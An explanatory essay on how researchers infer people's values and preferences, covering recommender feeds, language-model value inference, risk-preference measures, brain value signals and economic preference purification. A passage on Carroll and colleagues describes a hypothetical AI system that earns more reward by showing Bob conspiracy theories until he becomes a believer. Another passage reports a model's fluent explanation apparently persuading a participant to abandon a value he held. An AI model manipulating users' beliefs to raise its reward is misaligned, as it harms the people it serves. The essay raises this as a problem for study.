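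In a second task, participants used 15 posts to build a feed for an imaginary user. Their feeds resembled one ranked by engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. This is weaker evidence than it seems of a gap between what a person values and what that same person engages with, because the task compared what participants thought suitable for an imaginary person with what the posts' original Facebook audience had engaged with.

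One participant described liking a conspiracy theory post once and then being shown many similar posts. The feed's behavioural model left out curiosity, amusement and carelessness as reasons for liking a post, so it wrongly recorded the like as a lasting interest.

Relying on what people say also takes a behavioural model, so the coins aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Someone may give three coins to a science magazine because they think they ought to read it, yet be bored by a feed full of such posts. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having people design a feed for somebody else, but that makes the participants' answers less informative about what they want themselves.

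### Satisfaction estimated from clicks

*MTRec* (2025) describes an attempt to infer users' satisfaction from their clicks without asking them. The researchers use "mental reward" to mean a user's private feeling of how satisfying an item was. Clicks can be a poor guide to this reward, because someone might click on a news story for its headline and then feel uncomfortable after reading it. To estimate mental reward, the researchers assume that users act to maximise their total over time, and apply a form of IRL to records of their behaviour.

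This assumption is hard to reconcile with the problem the method is meant to solve. If headlines regularly mislead people, people don't reliably maximise their satisfaction when they click. The method can also use evidence from what people do next, since a reader who dislikes a story will probably avoid the topic afterwards. But a reader who keeps clicking and regretting it behaves just like one who enjoys every story, so the method can't distinguish them.

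The researchers say it is "almost impossible" to evaluate the estimates directly, because nobody has a record of users' true mental rewards. They offer two indirect checks. In data on Amazon books, the average estimated reward falls over a user's first ten steps, which they attribute to fatigue. But the steps are reviews, which a reader may write weeks apart. The model also gives low rewards to a noticeable share of the actions people actually took. The researchers treat this as a sign that it has detected clicks people regretted, but a model that estimated rewards badly would also give low rewards to some of people's choices.

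The method does improve recommendations by the usual measures. In a simulated shop, adding the estimated mental reward raised the click rate from 54% to 68% for one algorithm and from 71% to 91% for another. On a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, a week-long trial increased average viewing time by about 7%. These changes in behaviour don't show that users were more satisfied, because clicks are the signal the researchers set out to correct, and people also spend longer on an app when they find it hard to stop. A survey of users in both halves of the trial would have been a more relevant test.

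### Preferences or states of mind

Carroll and colleagues think "preferences" is a misleading word for what these methods produce. People's feedback also reflects their beliefs, moods, appetites and biases, and the methods don't separate these from preferences. As a result, a method can infer that people prefer clickbait or want a chatbot to flatter them. Carroll and colleagues instead propose saying that a learned reward function corresponds to a person's "cognitive state", which includes anything in the person that affects how they judge an outcome at the time.

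Attributing a change in behaviour to a person's state is often more accurate than attributing it to their values. If someone turns down breakfast because they have just eaten, it would be odd to say that their values have changed. Attributing such changes to state also discourages developers from treating one evening's clicks as a lasting fact about a person.

However, the new term still implies that whatever the method infers is in the person. The fondness for saving that the method inferred in Leila came from a one-penny error in the method and was never part of her state of mind. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would infer about them in their current state, so by definition that technique can't be wrong about the person. They accept that better techniques might separate beliefs and appetites from preferences, but doubt that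 anyone will ever fully manage it.

The change of term has a practical purpose, because AI systems can influence the states they learn from. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob judges each action differently depending on his state:

| Bob's state | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
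|---|---|---|
| As he is now | 10 | −100 |
| As a believer | −100 | 100 |

A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur scores 30 for leaving him alone three times. If it shows him conspiracy theories three times, it scores −100 once and then 100 twice, for a total of 100. It therefore does better by changing Bob, although Bob as he is now would be horrified by the idea. A developer who described both rows as Bob's preferences might not notice the problem.

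After separating the two states, the developer still has to decide which one to serve. In another of their examples, Diana is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise anyway, she will feel energetic and be glad that it did. Many people would trust Diana's later judgement but not Bob's. Yet her reward functions have the same numbers as his, so a system that had only those functions would have to treat Diana and Bob alike.

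## Whether inferred values agree with other evidence about the same person

A friend could probably tell Bob and Diana apart, because Diana may have said for years that she wants to be fitter, while Bob has never said he wants to believe in conspiracy theories. This evidence comes from outside the method that produced the reward functions, so it can help to show which inferred values belong to the person. If someone really values security, we would expect signs of it in what they say about themselves, in their choices on different tasks, and perhaps even in their brain.

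### A month of chatting and a 57-item questionnaire

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat with Day, a bot that behaved like a curious friend and was not instructed to ask about values. Over about a month, participants sent it an average of 159 messages each about things like work, food and computer games. They also completed a standard questionnaire on 19 values, rating from 1 to 6 how much each of 57 short descriptions, three per value, was like them. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same 57 items on their behalf.

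The model gave exactly the same rating as the person 30.1% of the time, and was within one point 63.6% of the time. If both had picked ratings at random, they would have matched exactly 16.7% of the time and been within a point 44.4% of the time. Agreement was much better for some values than for others:

| Value | Same rating | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
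| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Caring for people close to you | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| A safe and stable society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Freedom to develop your own ideas | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones. It is 1 if the ratings always match, and about 0 if shuffling the model's ratings among the participants would leave agreement about as good. For the freedom to develop your own ideas, three-quarters of the model's ratings were within a point of the participants' own, yet kappa was almost zero. This can happen when nearly everyone gives a similar rating, because the model can then come close to each person's rating without using any information about that person. For humility, the model's ratings were often a point or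 two out, but they better reflected the differences between participants.

The model also overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that it picked up this bias from its training data. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading language models a similar questionnaire about themselves, and the models scored self-direction high and tradition low, which lends some support to that suspicion. If a model has little evidence of someone's attitude to tradition and falls back on its own defaults, the result will still look like a fact about that person.

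The model sometimes treated silence as a lack of interest. One man gave himself a 5 for wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the model gave him a 2 because he never mentioned national security in his chats. Another man gave himself a 5 for wanting to be wealthy, but the model gave him a 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab. The model could also infer values that people hadn't talked about directly. It correctly gave a third man a 5 for national security based on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school.

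Some of the disagreements may come from the questionnaire. One woman realised afterwards that she had misread some items. Another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle, and a third worried that wanting a "secure and stable" country would make her sound like a Republican. The participants answered the questionnaire only once, so we can't tell how consistent their answers would have been if they had repeated it.

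### Why being convinced is weak evidence

When the researchers showed the study's 20 participants two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers and five preferred the model's. By the end of the study, 13 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. That statement was about AI in general, so their agreement doesn't tell us much about whether the model had understood their own values. At least eight of the 13 had preferred the questionnaire chart to the model's.

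Participants could also read the model's reasons for each rating, written in the first person as if by the participant. The man who had given himself a 5 for national security read that he didn't really think about it, and began to agree. He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded him to give up a value he held. Yun and colleagues recognise this problem, and say that participants' judgements are evidence of how well the model seemed to understand them, which may differ from how well it did.

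Blind ratings are more informative. In another part of the study, a language model wrote answers to five questions, such as what responsibility wealthy people have to society. Participants rated how much each answer was like them before learning what it was based on. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 77 for answers based on their chats, 73 for answers based on their questionnaire scores, 51 for answers based on random values, and 35 for answers meant to be the opposite of the participant's.

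The gap between 77 and 51 suggests that the model had learned something about the participants. However, people rated the style of the answers as well as their content, and the model had imitated each person's writing style. A harder test would be to write up the opinions from another participant's chats in this participant's style.

### Guessing at motives

Inferences about people are harder to check when they concern motives. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to infer people's motives from records such as screenshots of their computer use. The model writes down plain observations, groups them and suggests a motive for each group, then repeats the process with the motives. One observation can belong to several groups. For example, if a user is juggling administrative tasks, the model might group this with their volunteering and infer that they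 take on too much. It might also group it with a backlog of important work and infer that they are procrastinating.

In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, these inferences averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an existing method. Their average for accuracy was lower than the existing method's, 1.30 compared with 1.72, as we might expect, although Zhao and colleagues say that their method adds depth without sacrificing accuracy. It is easy to check that Amy uses a particular program to write her papers, but if the model infers that she prefers it because it makes her feel like a serious academic, even Amy may not know whether that's true.

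Zhao and colleagues then let an AI agent observe 12 people's computer use for at least four days and suggest things it could do for them. Suggestions based on the inferred motives scored significantly better for meeting people's underlying needs, and were just as useful in the short term. But a useful suggestion doesn't prove that the inferred motive was right. For example, blocking out Friday afternoon for important work could help Amy whether she takes on too much or procrastinates.

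### What people say they value and what they choose

Huang and colleagues compared people's questionnaire answers with their choices in dilemmas taken from Reddit, an online forum. In one dilemma, a mother learns that her ex-partner is taking their three-year-old son to play on his new girlfriend's bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. Each of the four possible responses represents a different value. One response is to insist on being consulted, and another is to suggest a meeting to clarify the agreement. The analysis covered 47 Americans, who each responded to more than 100 dilemmas and completed a 40-item questionnaire about ten values.

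The values people reported on a questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.41 with the values behind their choices in dilemmas, which Huang and colleagues call a gap between knowing and acting. However, this correlation appears to be based on the group's average scores for each of ten values. Two unrelated sets of ten numbers would show a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time.

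Group averages also can't show whether each person acts on the values they report. Suppose everyone rates tradition low but often chooses the traditional option in the dilemmas because it is sensible advice. The group will seem inconsistent, but the people who rate tradition relatively high may also be the ones who choose the traditional option most often. The questionnaire would then be a good guide to how people differ.

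Some evidence suggests that sensible advice affected the results. The ten language models made nearly identical choices in the dilemmas, and their average correlated with the human average at 0.99. Individual people differed widely, with correlations between pairs of participants ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. One explanation is that some values tended to be paired with more reasonable actions, and that people's preference for those actions became clear once their individual differences averaged out. Someone who suggests a meeting about the bouncy castle may not hold the value that option represents more strongly than other people do.

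The participants weren't entirely consistent either. When they saw the same dilemma again with the options reordered, they gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. That is far better than guessing among four options, but it limits how well any other measure could predict their choices. They also said only what somebody should do about a stranger's problem, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

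### Simulating a person's answers

Some researchers allow for this kind of inconsistency by comparing a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered a long social survey as each person. It matched about 69% of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the model a score of 0.85. A model given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics scored 0.71, so the interviews improved the predictions.

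A high score doesn't always mean that a model has captured much about the individual. Suppose 80% of people agree with a statement, and 88% give the same answer when asked again. A model that always answers "agree" would score 0.91 (0.80 / 0.88) without using any information about the individual.

A model's accuracy can also exceed people's own consistency. Someone who answers "agree" 75% of the time will repeat their answer only 62.5% of the time, but a model that always predicts "agree" for them will be right 75% of the time. Dividing its accuracy by their consistency gives a score of 1.2.

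Correlations across people are a better test of whether a model can tell one person from another. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins", which are language models that imitate particular people based on detailed information those people had already given about themselves. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. This makes it risky to treat a twin as a record of one person's values, especially if that person is unusual.

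### Measuring a taste for risk

Psychologists and economists have compared different measures of the same preference most thoroughly for risk. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a day of tests that produced 39 measures. Of these, 22 came from questionnaires about people's attitudes and tendencies, such as whether they generally take risks. Eight came from reports of risky habits, such as smoking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, most of which paid real money. In one, people pump up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it bursts.

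If all of these measured the same preference, the people who scored high on one measure should have scored high on the others. Mostly they didn't:

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two questionnaire measures | 0.20 |
| Two measures of habits | 0.18 |
| A questionnaire measure and a habit | 0.13 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.08 |
| A questionnaire measure and a task | 0.06 |
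| A habit and a task | 0.03 |

The behavioural tasks hardly agreed even with each other. Frey and colleagues ranked participants by willingness to take risks on each measure, then averaged each person's ranks. For the behavioural tasks, the averages looked almost the same as they would if the rankings were random.

The researchers also looked for a general factor, a single score that captures what many measures have in common, as general intelligence does for mental tests. They found one that was related to many of the questionnaires and habits, but to few of the behavioural tasks. It accounted for about 19% of the differences between people across all 39 measures. Like any such factor, it describes how people differ and may not cause their choices.

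Six months later, 109 of the participants took the tests again. The correlation between their old and new scores averaged 0.68 for questionnaires, 0.65 for habits and 0.46 for tasks. The correlation for the general factor was 0.85, so whatever this factor measures seems to last.

### Can unreliable tests explain the disagreement?

Two tests of the same thing will correlate weakly if each contains a lot of random error. Psychologists estimate the size of this effect with a simple formula:

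observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second test)

A test's reliability is the share of the differences in its scores that doesn't come from random error, and researchers often estimate it by giving the test twice. If questionnaires and tasks measured exactly the same preference, their true correlation would be 1, and their average reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.46 would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.56. The observed average was 0.06, which rises only to about 0.11 after correction for unreliability. When Frey and colleagues corrected each correlation separately, the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained.

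Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from much more data in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined results for 358 measures and 579,114 people. Average reliability was 0.61 for questionnaires, 0.60 for habits and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. By the same formula, a questionnaire and a task that measured the same thing should correlate at about 0.39, but correlations between different types of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Reliability also explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.

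The tasks therefore seem to measure something different from the questionnaires, and often from each other. People may construct their preferences during the task, with each task drawing their attention to different things. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found evidence that task design matters. People with better memory and number skills described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Behavioural tasks showed no such link on average, but the results varied widely between tasks, and how the tasks presented the choices helped to explain this variation.

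The questionnaires may also agree because they all measure the same self-image. Someone who likes to think of themselves as daring may say so on every form. The reports of habits don't rule this out, since they also come from the person. Friends' opinions are a better check because friends have seen how the person behaves, though they may share some of the person's illusions. Frey and colleagues cite a review of research on impulsiveness, a related trait, in which people's descriptions of themselves had a correlation of about 0.5 with other people's descriptions of them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks.

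Suppose a client tells an investment app that she is cautious about risk, then takes bold risks in a game with small prizes. On this evidence, her answer is probably a better guide to how she lives, and the game may predict little except her behaviour in similar games. An economist who trusts only choices made for real money would rely on the game instead. Adding more games of the same kind may not help much. When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one factor, its scores were not much more stable over six months than those of the separate tasks.

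Records of everyday life may be better evidence than a short game. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, higher than the average for questionnaires. But habits reflect more than a taste for risk. Someone may avoid dangerous driving only because they have no car, and a heavy smoker may be addicted. An app that inferred a general love of risk from cigarette purchases could therefore give very consistent results that were wrong.

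### Neurons that track what a drink is worth

Brain scans do not settle which measure of risk preference is right, because the links between people's brains and their risk taking differ from one measure to another, as the title of *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* indicates. Studies of simple choices between drinks have produced clearer results. In these studies, "subjective value" means how much an option is worth to the chooser, which is closer to utility than to a value such as security.

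Much of this work concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. According to the University of Strasbourg, the first study was at Harvard in 2006. In it, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues describe this line of research in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*. Researchers infer the relative value of the juices from the monkey's choices. For example, if it chooses one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape must be worth three drops of apple to it. They then look for neurons whose activity matches these values, and have found three main types:

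| Type of neuron | What its activity follows | Grape and apple example |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value | How much one of the juices on offer is worth | More active when there is more apple juice on offer, whichever juice the monkey picks |
| Chosen juice | Which juice the monkey picks | Active when it picks grape, whatever the amount |
| Chosen value | How much the monkey's pick is worth to it | Equally active for one drop of grape and three drops of apple |

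The chosen-value neurons are the most striking, because they seem to represent the value of different juices on the same scale. This evidence isn't fully independent of the behaviour, since researchers use the monkey's choices to predict how the neurons should respond. But the prediction could have failed. If the neurons had responded only to the number of drops, for instance, three drops of apple juice would have produced a stronger response than one drop of grape juice.

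Other laboratories have found related signals. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options, one after the other. When the second appeared, many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encoded the difference in value between the two. Brain scans show that parts of the same region in people respond to money, tastes, smells and attractive faces. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes a study in which activity in one part of the region tracked how much people would pay to see an attractive face.

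### Changing the value inside the brain

These findings show only that brain activity is correlated with subjective value. To find out whether the activity influences choices, researchers have to change it. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) did this by electrically stimulating monkeys' brains in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*. A weak current increased the subjective value of individual offers and shifted the monkeys' choices in the predicted direction. A strong current disrupted their ability to work out and compare values, which made their choices more erratic.

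The hardest test for an inferred value is whether it helps to cause choices. Evidence from the orbitofrontal cortex comes close to meeting this test for a utility function fitted to a monkey's choices between juices, so there is good reason to think the function describes something in the monkey. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) added evidence that this region helps to compare the options as well as to value them.

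Experiments that switch off parts of the orbitofrontal cortex have had mixed results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the middle part in rats made no difference to their choices. Kuwabara and colleagues switched off a part further to the side in mice, which severely disrupted the animals' choices between juices. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the experiments tested different species and different parts of the region. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that several other brain areas also carry signals of subjective value, and that interfering with those areas affects decisions too.

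Researchers also disagree about what the region is for. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals can make simple choices without it if they have already experienced what each option is worth. They discuss the view that it represents how a situation works, such as which events lead to which outcomes. An animal could use this knowledge to predict an outcome's value, so value signals would still appear there even if calculating value were not the region's main function.

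### The case that the brain usually manages without values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that people and animals make most decisions by giving each option a subjective value on one common scale and then comparing the values. They accept that the brain can do this when it has to.

Many choices don't require a common scale of value. If you are thirsty, you will take an orange over a car, and if you need to get somewhere, you will take the car. You can make both choices without knowing how much an orange is worth relative to a car. Hayden and Niv also mention that some of us spend time comparing brands of tuna to save less money than our time is worth. If the brain routinely put time and money on the same scale, we would be unlikely to make this mistake.

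People can also choose by simple rules that never produce an overall value for each option. For example, someone choosing between two phones might take the cheaper one if the prices differ by at least £50, and otherwise the one with the longer battery life.

| Phone | Price | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| A | £300 | 10 hours |
| B | £340 | 14 hours |
| C | £380 | 18 hours |

This buyer takes B over A and C over B, because the prices are close and the battery lasts longer. But they take A over C, because it is £80 cheaper. If we fit the softmax rule to these three choices, it gives all the phones the same utility, since each is chosen once and rejected once. We would conclude that the buyer doesn't care which phone they get and picks at random, when they actually follow a clear rule every time. Hayden and Niv say that rules like this can explain many odd patterns in how people choose between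 gambles.

Hayden and Niv also suggest that an animal might learn directly what to do in each situation, without learning what each option is worth. If pressing a lever brings juice, the animal could become more likely to press it again. An observer who recorded its choices could still calculate a value for the juice, but that value would exist only in the observer's calculations. Hayden and Niv compare this with the economist Milton Friedman's example of a billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if they knew geometry but doesn't need to know any.

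On this view, neurons that seem to track value may instead be involved in attention or movement, since animals pay more attention to better options and respond to them more vigorously. Hayden and Niv also warn of circular reasoning. If an apple is worth less after an orange, and more after somebody draws attention to it, we can explain any choice by saying that the value changed, and the word "value" then adds nothing to a list of recent events.

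Ballesta and colleagues' experiment is the strongest reply to the claim that the neurons merely correlate with value. If the weak current had only made the monkeys more alert or energetic, it probably wouldn't have favoured a particular offer. It might have drawn their attention to that offer, though, and people sometimes come to prefer things they have looked at for longer. The monkeys were also choosing between two juices in varying amounts, which are unusually easy to compare on a common scale. Hayden and Niv can therefore accept that the monkeys were calculating values and still deny that shoppers usually do.

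Mentalists can accept Hayden and Niv's argument. Hausman defines a preference as a comparison, so it can be real even if the brain never gives either option a number. Hayden and Niv agree that we may know we prefer an orange to an apple without consulting any such number. Their argument is a problem for the stronger claim that the numbers in a fitted reward function match quantities the brain calculates. The phone buyer is a harder case for mentalists, because the three choices don't fit any single ranking of the phones.

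It is also unclear how far the juice experiments apply to the things people care about most. In an article from WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa says that the same circuit probably underlies choices of career and spouse. *Economic and social values in the brain* links problems in a neighbouring and partly overlapping area to poor judgement and indecision, which is some evidence that the region matters for human decisions. But researchers worked out what grape juice was worth to a monkey by repeatedly offering it in different amounts. They can't do that with a career, so it would be much harder to find out which neurons, if any, track what a career is worth to someone.

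## Whether true preferences can be recovered from inconsistent choices

It can be hard to find out what even a coffee mug is worth to someone. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment in which they randomly assigned students to groups. They asked one group to choose between a mug and various sums of money, and gave another group mugs and asked whether they would sell them for the same sums. The median value of a mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

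*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) points out that sellers and choosers could leave with the same things, a mug or some money. Sellers probably value the mug more because they think about losing it while choosers think about gaining it, and losses matter more to people than gains, as in prospect theory.

Read and van Leeuwen found a similar effect in 1998, when they let workers choose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, that would arrive a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time the snack was due to arrive.

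Being hungry today seems a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, and already holding a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. Even if one of the mug valuations is a mistake, we can't tell from the experiment whether the owners' $7.12 is too high or the $3.12 from people without a mug is too low.

### Removing the mistakes

Many economists deal with inconsistent choices by preference purification. They treat the inconsistency as a sign of error, work out what the person would have chosen without the error, and count that as the person's true preference. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea popular in their book *Nudge*. Their standard is what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They argue that governments and companies can use this standard to make people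 better off "as judged by themselves".

Sometimes a choice is clearly a mistake. In some energy markets, suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. If a household pays £1,000 for energy it could have bought for £900, we can safely say it has chosen badly.

Infante and colleagues accept this case, which is easy because the tariffs differ only in what the household pays. Anyone can rank them by working out the bill, assuming only that customers would rather pay less. There is no such calculation for a mug or a Mars bar, because the right ranking depends on the person's own judgement, and that judgement changes from one situation to the other.

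### Correcting a choice between gambles

Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed an explicit method of purification in 2001. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model based on prospect theory, which separates how much the patient values each outcome from how the patient distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses. The doctor then removes the distortions and chooses a treatment using the values that remain.

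Infante and colleagues apply this method to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. The table shows the chance of each prize. The last two columns are invented to illustrate how the method works.

| Gamble | $2.5 million | $500,000 | Nothing | Value with distorted probabilities | Value with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.97 | 1.02 |
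| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this combination, because moving from gamble 1 to gamble 2 and moving from gamble 3 to gamble 4 both mean giving up an 11% chance of $500,000 for a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

Suppose $500,000 has a utility of 1 and $2.5 million a utility of 1.3, and the person treats a 99% chance as if it were 91%, an 11% chance as 20% and a 10% chance as 19%. Gamble 2 offers a 99% chance of at least $500,000 and a 10% chance of the extra 0.3 in utility, so its distorted value is 0.91 + 0.19 × 0.3, or about 0.97, which is less than the 1 for gamble 1. The distorted values reproduce the choices people usually make. With the true probabilities, gamble 2 has a higher value than gamble 1, so the analyst would conclude that the person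 was wrong to take the certain $500,000.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had set out axioms for expected utility theory, made the usual choices and decided that one of them must be an error. He imagined that a draw from 100 lottery tickets determined the prizes. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. The analyst in the illustration corrects the same pair of choices in the opposite direction. If the utility of $2.5 million were 1.08 instead of 1.3, the same distortions would still produce the usual choices, but the analyst would agree with Savage.

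More answers from the person could help determine that utility. But they wouldn't address Infante and colleagues' other objection, that it's hard to find any error in how people reason about these gambles. The question states the probabilities, so if we asked people how likely gamble 2 was to pay nothing, they would say 1%. They choose as if they had false beliefs about the odds, but they probably don't have such beliefs.

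### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues argue that economists who purify preferences treat each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences that don't depend on how the options are presented. The shell consists of limited attention, poor information, weak will and so on, and it distorts those preferences before the person acts on them. Economists use psychology to describe the shell, but they don't describe how the inner agent reasons or explain why its preferences would be consistent.

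To see whether better reasoning would produce consistent choices, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe who has everything that Thaler and Sunstein's standard requires. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, just as Joe does.

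If a rational person had to rank the cake and the fruit one way or the other, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and we would have no reason to say that Joe had held it all along.

Another possible reply is that the inner agent is what Kahneman calls System 2, our slow, reflective thinking, and the shell is System 1, our fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues doubt that this helps, because reflective thinking evolved later and seems to support automatic thinking when that runs into difficulty. We can't assume that reflective thinking could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

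They accept that a model with two systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They therefore allow that people may sometimes act against what they really want, but argue that inconsistent choices alone are poor evidence of this.

### Whether purification needs an inner agent

Hausman, who had supported a cautious form of purification, replied that we can sometimes identify a true preference without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can say that his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Hausman also suggested that economists could run experiments that present the options without bias.

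Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer by adding details about Joe. He also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about keeping resolutions. In front of the mirror, he regrets the cake. But he would also regret reaching the cafeteria with only enough money for the fruit. If we asked Joe which setting brings out his true self, his answer might depend on where he was.

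They are equally sceptical about unbiased experiments. In preference reversals between bets, for example, neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

The story about the mirror shows that one moment of regret can't establish which option is better for Joe, but it is a less convincing reason to disregard regret altogether. If Joe regretted eating the cake for weeks, wherever he was, but got over missing it within minutes when he chose the fruit, that would be fairly good evidence that he would be better off with the fruit.

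Beck, who defended mentalism against behaviourists, defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of the person whose attitudes all fit together, and who is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing the fruit, but he intends to have the cake. Changing his intention to have the cake would make him coherent. This definition doesn't involve an inner agent, because it requires only that the preferences cohere, whether or not any part of Joe could have reasoned his way to them.

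This is a good answer to the complaint about missing psychology. But Beck recognises that there may be several equally small ways to make a person coherent. Joe would also be coherent if he kept his plan to have cake and became a little less strict about his health. Someone whose answers matched both medians in the mug experiment could become consistent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or any figure in between.

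Beck's purified preferences are also hypothetical, so they need not be states of the actual person. He treats them as evidence about what is good for someone. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains why economists who want to respect people's own judgement face difficulties if true preferences aren't real states of mind. If a true preference is an actual state that the person fails to act on, every inconsistent choice becomes a case of weak will, which isn't a plausible account of the Allais gambles. But if a true preference is only what the person would want under ideal conditions, it may have little to do with what they want now. For example, a person might have no desire to read if they already knew everything published, but that would be a bad reason to take away their books today.

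### Keeping only the rankings that hold in every situation

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to respect people's choices without correcting them. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that the analyst doesn't count as relevant to the person's welfare, such as the order of a list or which option is the default. They then define a strict ranking, P*:

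x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation the analyst admits

Imagine one person whose answers match both medians in the mug experiment, and suppose the analyst admits both ways of asking.

| Sum of money | When choosing | When selling | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug above money |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | None |
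| $8 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | Money above mug |

P* leaves every price between $3.12 and $7.12 unranked against the mug, and Bernheim and Rangel recommend accepting that ambiguity. They prove that, under weak assumptions, P* never cycles, so a planner who follows it won't recommend a series of "improvements" that leads back to the start. They also prove that no other ranking that always respects people's choices can rank more pairs of options.

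The main drawback is that P* may leave many options unranked. In one example, a shopper takes strawberry jam when only one other flavour is available, but takes nothing when there are thirty. P* doesn't rank taking the jam above taking nothing, or the reverse. That seems reasonable, because the shopper may really like the jam or may really want to avoid the decision.

The analyst also has to decide which features of a situation are ancillary and which choices to admit. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking which features would stay the same if a planner made the choice instead. Those features, such as the colour of a car, are part of the option. Features that would change, such as the moment at which the person chooses, are ancillary conditions. By this test, the workers' hunger when they eat the snack is part of the option, but their hunger when they choose it is ancillary.

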